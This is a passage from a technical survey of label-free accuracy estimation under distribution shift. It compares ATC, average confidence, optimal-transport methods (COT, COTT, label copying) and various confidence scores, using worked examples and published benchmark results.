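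Lu and colleagues attribute ATC's advantage over AC to its resistance to outliers. When a wrong prediction's score rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the mean confidence rises, but the number of scores above a threshold of 0.8 stays the same. This explains the effect of extreme scores, but a threshold also affects middling ones, which can make ATC worse than AC.

### Why ATC underestimates a calibrated classifier

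Kivimäki and colleagues included ATC in their simulation of a classifier that is calibrated by construction. Unlike AC, ATC underestimated the true accuracy, and the gap widened as the shift grew.

The distributions they used show why. Each score came from one of three groups, mostly high, middling or mostly low, and the shift changed only how common each group was. Calculating from the published settings gives a threshold of about 0.80 and these figures:

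| Group of scores | Share, source → target | Predictions that are right | Scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 90% → 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Middling | 8% → 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Mostly low | 2% → 5% | 5% | 0% |

On the source data, ATC counts slightly too many of the high group as correct and far too few of the middling group, and the two errors cancel because the high group is much larger. The shift replaces high scores with middling and low ones. Half of the middling predictions are correct, but ATC counts only a tenth of them as correct. At the full shift, the calculated ATC estimate is about 81%, while the true accuracy is about 84%.

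More generally, a prediction with confidence 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total in AC, whereas ATC rounds it to 0 or 1. If the classifier is fully calibrated on the target, the error of ATC is

$$\mathrm{ATC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = \mathbb{E}_T\big[(1-S)\,A\big] - \mathbb{E}_T\big[S\,(1-A)\big],$$

where $A$ is again 1 for scores at or above $t$. The first term is what ATC adds by rounding up and the second what it loses by rounding down. A shift toward scores just below the threshold enlarges the second term, so the estimate is too low. The opposite can happen too. If many scores fall from 0.98 to 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the accuracy of a calibrated classifier drops by 13 points on those inputs, while ATC does not change at all.

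This also suggests why ATC does so well on images. In the ten-score example, mean confidence fell by 12.3 points, but the fraction of scores above the threshold fell by 30 points because many scores moved a short distance across it. For a calibrated classifier, mean confidence falls by the right amount, so a larger fall makes the accuracy estimate too low. An overconfident network's confidence typically falls too little under shift, and ATC makes up some of the difference, though not nearly enough on Nonliving-26. That would explain how ATC can underestimate accuracy in the simulation yet often overestimate it on real images.

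ATC is also noisier than AC in the simulation, because each prediction contributes a 0 or a 1 instead of a number in between. At the full shift, with batches of 500 predictions, the standard deviation is about 1.8 points for ATC and 1.2 for AC.

### Tabular data and tied scores

The experiments with seven classifiers and a straight or circular true boundary favor AC as well. Averaged over all classifiers and degrees of shift, Kivimäki and colleagues found these errors, in points:

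| True boundary | ATC, raw scores | ATC, recalibrated scores | AC, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Circle | 8.6 | 12.6 | 4.2 |

The effect of good calibration was clearest for XGBoost. With the straight boundary and raw scores, its ATC error grew from 1.3 to 6.1 points as hard inputs became more common, while its AC error stayed at about 1 point. But the random forest's calibration got worse under the same shift, and by the end ATC was more accurate than AC, with an error of 1.6 points on raw scores compared with 2.9 for AC after recalibration. ATC was still inaccurate for a model of the wrong shape. Its error reached 32 points for logistic regression on the circle with raw scores.

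The averages are also high for a reason unrelated to shift. The nearest-neighbors classifier takes a vote among the training examples closest to each input. With five neighbors, the usual default, the winning class can have only three, four or five votes, so the confidence is always 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose 10% of validation scores are 0.6, 30% are 0.8 and 60% are 1. ATC can then estimate the accuracy only as 60%, 90% or 100%, depending on the threshold. If the accuracy is 75%, every threshold gives an estimate at least 15 points off, even on the source data.

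In the straight-boundary experiment, ATC with raw nearest-neighbor scores was off by 22.4 points before any shift and by 28.1 at the end. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest the coarse scores may be the cause and that more neighbors might help. Recalibration lowered the final error, but only to 13.2 points.

Recalibration can also create ties, because isotonic regression fits a curve with flat stretches, and all scores on a flat stretch become equal. For logistic regression on the circle, where nearly all the recalibrated scores were around 80%, the ATC error on unshifted data rose from 2.0 to 64.6 points. The true accuracy was 80%, so the estimate must have been about 15%. AC was off by 1.4 points on the same recalibrated scores, because ties do not affect an average.

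Users can detect this problem before deployment by applying ATC to a second labeled sample from the source, or even to the validation set itself. If the estimate does not match the accuracy on that data, too many scores are tied. For a binary classifier, raw scores are safer to use than recalibrated ones, because recalibration that keeps the scores in order can't improve the estimate and may create ties.

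### Choosing between ATC and AC

Recent comparisons on images still favor ATC over the simple averages. In the MOVAL tests by Li and colleagues, ATC had an MAE of 4.4 points, compared with 7.3 for AC after temperature scaling and 10.4 for DoC. Scaling the scores before applying ATC made almost no difference (4.5 points), but using a separate threshold for each predicted class lowered the error to 3.5.

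Newer methods keep the counting step but change the score. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li and colleagues blend the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a vision-language model, and score each input by how well the classifier's output agrees with the blend. As in ATC, they choose a threshold on labeled source data and count the scores on each side. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points across 18 groups of image shifts, about half the error of AC, but the method requires a second model that can recognize the same classes.

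Dispersity, which is how widely the predictions spread over the classes, may also be a useful signal. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares measures based on confidence, dispersity, or both, and those that combine the two generally did best. ATC ignores which classes are predicted, so if a shift makes a network assign almost every image to one class with high confidence, the ATC estimate stays high.

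ATC is the better choice for image and text networks that tend to be overconfident under shift, if the scores are finely graded and the validation set is large. AC is better for a classifier that is likely to stay calibrated on the target, such as a well-fitted boosted-tree model on simple tabular data, and it is also less noisy on small batches. Good calibration on the source is not enough reason to choose AC, since ATC still did better in tests by Garg and colleagues on networks calibrated with temperature scaling. A labeled batch from an earlier shift is more informative, because it shows whether confidence fell as fast as accuracy.

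Without such a batch, a user can't safely assume that the true accuracy lies between the two estimates. Both can be far too high when most of the errors are confident, as in the worst cases on Nonliving-26.

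## Matching outputs to an expected mix of labels: optimal transport

ATC, AC and DoC all ignore which classes the network predicts, so their accuracy estimates can stay high when a shift makes the network label almost every photograph a cat. If we know that only a tenth of the photographs show cats, we can tell that most of those predictions are wrong. Confidence optimal transport (COT) uses this kind of knowledge. It assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data, and estimates the error from how poorly the classifier's outputs fit that mix.

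### Accuracy estimation as a matching problem

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Suppose several bakeries supply several cafés, each café needs a fixed number of loaves, and each route has its own price per loaf. An optimal plan fills all the orders as cheaply as possible. In COT, the classifier's outputs correspond to the loaves and the class labels to the orders. When there are as many labels as outputs, some optimal plan gives each output exactly one label.

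Lu and colleagues, who developed COT, write a label as a list of numbers, with 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The cost of giving label $y$ to an input $x$ is the largest gap between this list and the softmax output. The gap at class $y$ is $1 - p_y(x)$. The remaining probabilities add up to that same amount, so no other gap can exceed it, and

$$\text{cost}(x, y) = 1 - p_y(x).$$

If a network gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat, the cost of matching it to the label "cat" is 0.3. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier version of the method, which gets the same cost by adding up the gaps between the network's probabilities and the label's (1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class), then halving the sum.

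Lu and colleagues write the average cost of the optimal plan as $W_\infty$, a Wasserstein distance. Their infinity sign means that the cost of each pair is the largest gap within it, and the distance is the ordinary average of these costs over pairs. In most texts, $W_\infty$ instead stands for the longest distance that anything has to travel.

If the labels may come in any mix, the lowest-cost label for each output is the class that the classifier predicted, at a cost of 1 minus the confidence. The average of these costs is the error rate that AC estimates, so requiring a particular mix of labels can't lower the estimated error. Lu and colleagues think this is why AC so often overestimates accuracy. But an accuracy estimate can be higher than those from other matchings and still be below the true accuracy, as can happen with AC when the classifier is underconfident.

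### Fixing the mix of labels

COT requires the matched labels to follow the source proportions. If $m_i$ is the label matched to input $x_i$, the estimated error is

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{COT}} = \min_{m}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p_{m_i}(x_i)\big),$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of handing out $n$ labels in those proportions. The method needs no source inputs at this stage, since a list of labels in the right proportions is enough.

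Take a classifier with two classes that were equally common on the source, and four target inputs:

| Probability of class 1 | Label under AC | Cost | Label under COT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 1 | .1 | 1 | .1 |
| .8 | 1 | .2 | 1 | .2 |
| .7 | 1 | .3 | 2 | .7 |
| .6 | 1 | .4 | 2 | .6 |
| Mean | | .25 | | .40 |

AC estimates an error of 25%. COT must assign two labels of class 2, and it assigns them to the two least certain outputs because those are closest to that label. This raises the estimate to 40%. If the four inputs are balanced, two belong to class 2, but the classifier predicts class 1 for all four, so the true error is 50%. COT's estimate is closer than AC's but still too low.

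The difference between the two estimates comes only from outputs that had to change their label:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{COT}} = \hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{AC}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_{\hat{y}_i}(x_i) - p_{m_i}(x_i)\big).$$

When the predicted classes already come in the source proportions, each output is matched to its own predicted class, and COT equals AC. If a network mistakes cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats, these errors leave the class proportions unchanged, so COT does not correct for the network's overconfidence. Lu and colleagues therefore warn in the earlier paper that COT underestimates the error of an overconfident model, and both papers first apply temperature scaling on the source data.

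COT can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the same four probabilities are calibrated and the classes occur in a ratio of three to one in both the source and target data. The true error averages 25%, which AC estimates correctly. COT must assign one class 2 label to the output of .6, so it estimates 30%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier predicts common classes more often than they occur, because it always picks the most likely class, and COT counts part of that surplus as error.

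### Pseudo-label shift

Pseudo-labels are the classes that the classifier predicts, treated as if they were true labels. Pseudo-label shift is the distance between their mix and the true mix on the target. With $\hat{q}_k$ for the share of predictions that name class $k$ and $q_k$ for the true share of that class,

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\hat{q}_k - q_k\big|.$$

If a network labels 70% of the images as cats and 30% as dogs, but the true split is 50% cats and 50% dogs, $d$ is 20 points.

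The true error is at least $d$. In this example, at least 20% of the images must be dogs that the network classified as cats. But the error can be much larger than $d$. With two classes, let $a$ be the share of inputs that the classifier wrongly assigns to class 1 and $b$ the share that it wrongly assigns to class 2. The error is $a + b$, whereas $d$ is $|a - b|$, so $d$ equals the error when all the mistakes go in one direction and is zero when $a = b$.

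COT's main guarantee concerns this quantity. If the classes really are as common on the target as on the source, then

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{COT}} \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

This holds because at least a share $d$ of the outputs must take a label other than the predicted one. The classifier gave each of those labels a probability of at most ½, since the predicted class received at least as much. Each such match therefore has a transport cost of at least ½.

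AC has no such lower bound. If a classifier assigns every input to class 1 with certainty, but the classes are balanced, AC estimates an error of zero, while COT gives the correct 50%. The factor of one half cannot be improved without further assumptions, because if the classifier is certain about only half of the inputs and gives class 1 barely more than 50% on the rest, COT estimates an error of about 25% when the true error is still 50%.

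Lu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between AC's error and pseudo-label shift on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They call this error "miscalibration", which here means a lack of calibration in the large. The error of a method that compares two networks' predictions also rose with pseudo-label shift. COT's error depended much less on pseudo-label shift.

The paper offers no theory for this correlation, but part of it follows from arithmetic. When a network predicts a few classes too often with high confidence, AC's error estimate can fall below $d$. The true error is at least $d$, so AC then underestimates it. Computing $d$ on a real target requires the true class mix, which is unknown, so COT substitutes the source mix.

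### COTT: counting costs instead of averaging them

Confidence optimal transport with thresholding (COTT) borrows the counting step of ATC:

1. Match the validation outputs to labels in the source proportions.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the fraction of matches costing at least $t$ equals the error on the validation set.
3. Match the target outputs in the same way and report the fraction of matches that cost at least $t$ as the estimated error.

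In the balanced example, a threshold of .5 would count the costs of .7 and .6 as errors and those of .1 and .2 as correct, which gives the true error of 50%.

Lu and colleagues added the threshold because the costs have a heavy tail and they consider ATC, which also uses a threshold, resistant to outliers. They also found that many costs stay close to zero even when a network does very badly, which lowers COT's average. Counting the costs above the threshold can offset this, because each one counts as a whole error.

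The threshold also removes the bias that COT can have on the source itself, because COTT reproduces the validation error by design (apart from ties). In the calibrated example with a ratio of three to one, the costs are .1, .2, .3 and .6. A threshold between .3 and .6 gives the correct 25%, whereas COT gave 30%.

COT's guarantee does not hold for COTT in general, but COTT has a stronger one when $t$ is at most ½. Every output that takes a label other than its predicted class then has a transport cost of at least ½ and counts as an error, so the estimate is at least $d$. Users can compute $t$ from the validation set, so they know in advance whether this guarantee applies. Like COT's guarantee, it requires the class mix to be unchanged.

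### Computing time and sample size

The time to find the optimal matching grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs makes it take about eight times as long. Lu and colleagues solve a problem with 10,000 inputs in around 10 seconds. For larger target sets, they draw random batches of at most 10,000 and average the estimates. At this rate, matching 50,000 inputs would take about 20 minutes all at once but less than a minute in five batches.

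Small batches are another problem for COT. In the earlier paper, it worked best with at least ten samples per class on average and got worse with one or two, while ATC was insensitive to the sample size. Chance variation in the class mix can explain this. Suppose a classifier is always right and completely certain, and it receives 200 random inputs from 100 equally common classes. Some classes turn up four or five times and others not at all, so COT has to give about 27% of the outputs a wrong label, and it estimates an error of 27% when the true error is zero. With 10,000 inputs, the false error is still about 4%. The effect is smaller for uncertain outputs, because changing their labels adds less to the estimated error.

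### Results on images and text

Lu and colleagues compared the estimators on eleven datasets, using ResNets for images and DistilBERT for text. The table gives MAE in points, averaged over three training runs. ATC uses negative entropy as its score.

| Source and shift | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
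| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Entity-30, unseen subclasses | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subclasses | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments, demographic groups | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

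COT beat AC on every dataset, as expected if AC's accuracy estimates are usually too high, since COT can only lower them. It beat ATC less consistently and did worse than ATC on unseen subclasses. Knowing the class mix was not enough there, and only COTT, which adds a threshold, reduced the error. COTT also largely avoided ATC's worst failures on Nonliving-26, though its average error there was still large, at 10.5 points.

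COT seems less sensitive than ATC to the choice of network. The earlier paper tested both on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes. With a ResNet-50, COT's error was 3.2 points and ATC's was 3.5. With VGG-11, an older and simpler network, COT's error was 2.0 points and ATC's was 7.4.

The last three rows come from WILDS, where the class proportions differ between source and target. Lu and colleagues blame this difference for COTT's poor result on online comments, where it overestimated the error. COT uses the same proportions as COTT but was off by only 1.2 points. Perhaps the wrong proportions raised COT's estimate by about as much as overconfidence lowered it, though this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

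### When the source mix is wrong

COT can overestimate error when the class mix changes. For example, a perfect and completely certain classifier that moves from data with equal classes to data with a ratio of 80 to 20 predicts the new ratio correctly, but COT forces 30% of the outputs to take the wrong label and reports an error of 30%. The mix of predictions can change because the classifier has become worse or because the true class mix has changed, and COT always counts the change as error.

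Lu and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for this situation. The floor of $d/2$ drops by the distance between the source and target class mixes, so it reaches zero once that distance is half the pseudo-label shift. They then tested mild changes in the class mix by drawing new proportions at random around the original ones. COTT's error on CIFAR-10 corruptions rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above ATC's 3.1. On the unseen subclasses of Nonliving-26, COTT's error was still much lower than ATC's, at 8.7 points against 16.1.

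Radar provides a favorable test, because the background changes while the mix of targets can stay much the same. Zang and colleagues used COT and COTT, under the names POT and TPOT, on networks that detect ships and buoys at sea. Their data consist of 71 recordings made over three days in sea states from 2 to 5. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error on the other 70. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating the result, they averaged the errors within ranges of true error rate and then gave each range equal weight. These balanced errors, in points, are not directly comparable with the MAE figures above:

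| Estimator | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| COT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| COTT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The gap is much wider than on photographs, probably because rough water makes a detector err mostly in one direction, so pseudo-label shift is close to the total error. With five classes, mistakes can cancel in more ways in the overall mix, which may be why the estimates get worse. The result also depends on the ratio of targets to background being about the same in every recording. This would not hold for a radar in use if the number of ships rose sharply.

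COTT is therefore a good choice when people have outside reasons to expect a stable class mix, such as a fixed production process or reliable records from earlier months. If the mix may have changed, one option is ATC, which does not depend on the mix in the same way. Another is to estimate the new class proportions first, though this requires its own assumptions.

A known class mix can also improve the predictions themselves. *OTTER* (2024) does this for zero-shot models, which classify inputs without training on labeled examples of the task. It matches outputs to a specified label mix, minimizing the total $-\log p_y(x)$, and uses the matched labels as the new predictions. In the balanced example, the two least certain inputs would move to class 2. Since this changes the classifier, COT's estimate for the old predictions no longer applies.

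### Moving labels between inputs

Optimal transport can also be used to estimate accuracy by comparing inputs instead of softmax outputs. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) match each target input to a similar source input, usually by squared distance, and copy the source input's label. They then score the classifier on the target inputs as if the copied labels were true, without using its confidence.

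The method suits shifts that alter an input but not its label, such as dirt on a camera lens. Suppose a transformation turns source inputs into target inputs and changes each input's label probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$. The team proves that, for losses between 0 and 1, copying labels along this transformation gives an estimate within $2\varepsilon$ of the true loss. In practice, the transformation is unknown and the matching only approximates it. On corrupted digits, clothing pictures and medical images, more than 85% of the copied labels were correct.

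Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, mainly aims to find the cause of a drop in performance. It undoes the shift in some features by replacing their values with the matched source values, then measures how the estimated loss changes. Shapley values divide the total change among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others. For a blurred or spotted image, this can show which part of the damage misled the classifier.

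Copied labels are badly wrong when the population changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tested this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The table gives the error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Importance weighting counts each source example in proportion to its density ratio.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Copied labels |
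|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | .12 | .01 | .41 |
| A database fault erased activity records | .09 | .16 | .05 |
| Both | .06 | .11 | .36 |

After the database fault, active users appeared inactive but were no more likely to leave, so their old labels still applied. When users actually became less active, more of them left, but the matching paired these users with active source users and copied labels that were no longer correct. The two changes can look identical in the recorded data, so an engineer needs other evidence, such as logs of failed database operations, to tell them apart.

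The results were similar on the twelve tabular datasets of the TableShift benchmark when the researchers combined population differences with missing values. Copied labels gave an average F1 error of 12.2 points, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change. The researchers' own method reduced the error to 2.6 points. It reproduces the missing values on labeled source data, then reweights those data to match the new population.

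Copying labels also depends on the class mix, because a full matching uses every source label. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) measured how much the copied labels improve when the matching uses the true target mix, and how much of that gain remains when the mix is estimated. On single-cell data, standard estimators of class proportions recovered only 5% to 18% of the gain. They assume pure label shift, and a change in how the cells are measured violates that assumption. A first pass that estimated the mix from each cell's nearest neighbors recovered 69%, but no estimator was best on both shifts compared.

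## Which confidence score to use

The largest softmax probability is the usual confidence score, but researchers have tried several other ways of turning a classifier's output into one number. How well these work depends partly on the estimator that uses them.

ATC needs scores that rank right predictions above wrong ones across the source and target data together, not just within the target. The scores can be in any unit. Suppose a dirty lens lowers every target score by the same amount but changes no prediction. Right predictions still rank above wrong ones within the target, but some right predictions now fall below the source threshold, so ATC underestimates the accuracy.

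AC and DoC require scores on a probability scale. AC also requires the mean score to equal the accuracy. DoC still works if the mean score is off by a constant amount, but a one-point fall in the mean score must match a one-point fall in accuracy.

### Five scores for one output

The example again uses the classifier whose logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities, $z_j$ are the logits, and $T$ is a temperature, set to 1 in the example.

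| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $\max_j p_j$ | 0.84 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ | −0.52 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.73 |
| Doctor | $\big(\sum_j p_j^2 - 1\big) / \sum_j p_j^2$ | −0.38 |
| Energy | $T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$ | 4.17 |

If you draw two labels independently from the softmax probabilities, they agree with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$, and the Doctor score is minus the odds that they differ. Energy has two sign conventions. The formula above follows that of Li and colleagues, in which a higher value means more confidence, while *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* puts a minus sign in front.

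Two more outputs show what each score keeps and what it discards:

| Logits | Probabilities | Maximum | Negative entropy | Margin | Doctor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | .84, .11, .04 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 0.73 | −0.38 | 4.17 |
| 4, 2.31, −6 | .84, .16, .00 | 0.84 | −0.43 | 0.69 | −0.36 | 4.17 |
| 14, 12, 11 | .84, .11, .04 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 0.73 | −0.38 | 14.17 |

Maximum probability uses only the top class, so it is the same in all three rows. The second output has one strong rival class instead of two weak ones. Entropy and Doctor use all the probabilities, and they rise because the classifier has in effect ruled out a class. The margin falls because it compares the top class only with its strongest rival.

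Energy is the only score here that distinguishes the third output from the first. Adding 10 to every logit adds 10 to the energy but leaves the softmax unchanged. The overall level of the logits may indicate how familiar an input is, which is why people use energy to detect unusual inputs, but it may not help predict whether the classifier is correct.

With two classes, ATC gives the same estimate with any of the softmax scores, but energy can give a different one. Li and colleagues' results show this for brain scans, where a network labels each point of the image as lesion or not. In estimating F1 on artificially altered scans, ATC was off by 15.3 points with maximum probability, entropy or Doctor, and by 24.8 with energy.

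### Putting a score on a probability scale

To use these scores with AC and DoC, Li and colleagues first squeeze them into the range from 0 to 1. For entropy they take logarithms to base $K$, the number of classes, and add 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{ent}} = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_K p_j.$$

An output that puts all its probability on one class scores 1, and a uniform output scores 0. For Doctor and energy, the ends of the scale are the smallest and largest scores in the data.

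A confidence score can lie between 0 and 1 without being the probability that the prediction is right. The first output in the table scores 0.84 by maximum probability but 0.52 by rescaled entropy. With 100 classes, an output that splits 60 to 40 between two of them has a maximum probability of 0.60 and an entropy score of 0.85. Energy is the most arbitrary score, since its scale depends on the extremes that happen to occur. The average energy score, without adjustment, differed from the true accuracy by 29 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 5 on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 42 on skin-lesion images. I would not draw any conclusion from the smaller error on CIFAR-100.

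The further adjustment is the team's usual temperature, fitted separately for each score. It sets each score's level on the source data, but the scores still differ in how fast they fall under a shift.

### Entropy or maximum probability for ATC

Garg and colleagues ran ATC with both scores on 19 multiclass combinations of dataset and shift. Without temperature scaling, entropy had the lower error in all 19. After scaling it won 12 and lost seven. Some of the results, as MAE in points:

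| Source and shift | Maximum, raw | Entropy, raw | Maximum, scaled | Entropy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Handwritten digits, other digit datasets | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Entity-30, unseen subclasses | 17.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 16.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

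After scaling, entropy does worse than maximum probability in the ImageNet row for corruptions but better in the other ImageNet row, so the best score for a given network can depend on the shift, which the user doesn't know. The loss on corruptions comes from combining entropy with scaling, since raw entropy did about as well there as scaled maximum probability. A temperature above 1 raises the small probabilities of hundreds of unlikely classes, and entropy counts all of them. This may make scaled entropy overreact to noise, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

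Entropy's gains are most useful on unseen subclasses, where ATC is least accurate. Using entropy improved ATC's estimates on all four BREEDS datasets, by 2 to 4 points after scaling. Entropy is therefore a reasonable default for ATC, and leaving out the scaling is the cautious choice if the target is likely to contain noisy or blurred images. Entropy isn't better for every estimator. In Guillory and colleagues' regressions, the change in entropy predicted accuracy on natural shifts less well than the change in maximum probability.

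### Four scores and an ensemble

The widest comparison of scores comes from the MOVAL tests by Li and colleagues. Their overall average for each estimator pools four scores, which hides large differences among them. The skin-lesion images come from seven collections outside the source. MAE in points:

| Target data | Estimator | Maximum | Entropy | Doctor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | AC, scaled | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
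| | DoC | 11.7 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| | ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | AC, scaled | 6.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| | DoC | 9.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| | ATC | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Skin lesions, other collections | AC, scaled | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| | DoC | 15.3 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| | ATC | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.9 |

With AC, Doctor was the best score on all three datasets and energy the worst. With ATC, the three softmax scores performed nearly the same on the corrupted images, while energy was clearly worse on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on skin lesions. Changing the estimator usually mattered more than changing the score. With maximum probability as the score, switching from scaled AC to ATC reduced the estimation error by about 2 to 3 points on each dataset. Switching between softmax scores reduced ATC's error by less.

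Li and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of scores is the most robust choice. For accuracy, theirs averages three versions of ATC: one with maximum probability and one with entropy, both after temperature scaling, and one with energy. Each version has a separate threshold for every predicted class. Averaging has a modest guarantee. If the three estimates miss the accuracy by $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, with signs, then

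$$\left|\frac{e_1+e_2+e_3}{3}\right| \le \frac{|e_1|+|e_2|+|e_3|}{3},$$

so the ensemble is never worse than its average member, and it is better whenever some members are too high and others too low.

| Target data | Maximum | Entropy | Energy | Average of the three errors | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
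| Skin lesions, other collections | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

On the corrupted photographs, the ensemble barely improved on its average member, which means its three members usually erred in the same direction. On skin lesions, it beat all three. The main result is a reduction in error from 4.9 points with the best earlier method to 3.1 with the ensemble. Most of that gain comes from the separate thresholds, since maximum probability alone averages 3.2 over the three datasets when it uses them. Li and colleagues use different trios for different tasks and metrics and describe the members as the best methods, so the test results may have influenced the choice.

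They also suggest comparing the estimates from several scores. If these diverge widely, the shift may be more severe than a change of scanner or imaging protocol, and someone should review the outputs or label a sample. This seems a sensible alarm, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because every score comes from the same logits and they can all be wrong together, as on CIFAR.

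### Scores for a whole batch

The scores so far describe one prediction at a time. Others describe a whole batch, and some of these also account for dispersity, the spread of the predictions over the classes.

Put the softmax outputs for $n$ inputs and $K$ classes into a matrix $P$ with one row per input. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) proposes the nuclear norm of this matrix, the sum of its singular values, divided by the largest value it could have:

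$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\cdot n}}.$$

Singular values measure how far the rows of a matrix extend in perpendicular directions. If a network gives every input the same output, all the rows point the same way and only one singular value is above zero. Predictions in more classes add directions, and more confident predictions make the rows longer, so both increase the norm.

Mutual information is an alternative that combines the same two properties. It is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs. Four small batches, each with four inputs and two classes, show how the measures differ:

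| Outputs | Mean confidence | Mutual information | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two predictions in each class | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 80% sure, two predictions in each class | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Certain, all four predictions in class 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class, every time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

AC does not distinguish the third batch from the first, and mutual information does not distinguish the third from the fourth. The nuclear norm distinguishes both pairs.

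*MANO* (2024) starts from the logits instead, because the exponential in the softmax exaggerates differences between them. The method, MaNo, first measures how far the softmax outputs are from uniform on average. If the distance is above a fixed limit, it keeps the softmax. Otherwise it replaces $e^z$ by the first terms of its series, $1 + z + z^2/2$, and divides by the sum over classes as usual. For the logits 4, 2 and 1 this gives 13, 5 and 2.5, and hence 0.63, 0.24 and 0.12 in place of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With $q_{ij}$ for these new values, the score for the batch is

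$$\left(\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_{ij}^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

Confident rows raise it, but spread over classes has no effect, since each row contributes separately.

### Correlation is not an estimate

Estimating accuracy from the nuclear norm or the MaNo score requires a regression fitted on labeled shifted datasets, as in fitted DoC, because neither score is itself an accuracy. The MaNo score, for example, cannot exceed $K^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.18 for 1,000 classes, even if every prediction is certain and correct.

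Researchers therefore usually judge these scores by $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy across target sets that a straight-line fit on the scores explains. A high $R^2$ doesn't mean a small error, since an estimator that is always exactly 20 points too high has an $R^2$ of 1. The following figures from *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, an extension of the 2023 paper, are therefore not comparable with any MAE. Each is averaged over three to five networks.

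| Target data | AC | ATC | MaNo | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .891 | .902 | .892 | .986 | .992 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | .772 | .761 | .889 | .956 | .989 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | .876 | .859 | .814 | .979 | .981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions that use scene depth | .956 | .985 | .934 | .964 | .975 |

The nuclear norm was the most consistent of the twelve scores in this benchmark. ATC beat it in the last row, but on ordinary ImageNet corruptions ATC's $R^2$ fell to .409 for one network, ConvNeXt, where the nuclear norm reached .967. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across the target sets, predictions from the fitted line typically miss by about 3 points at an $R^2$ of .98 and by nearly 7 at an $R^2$ of .89.

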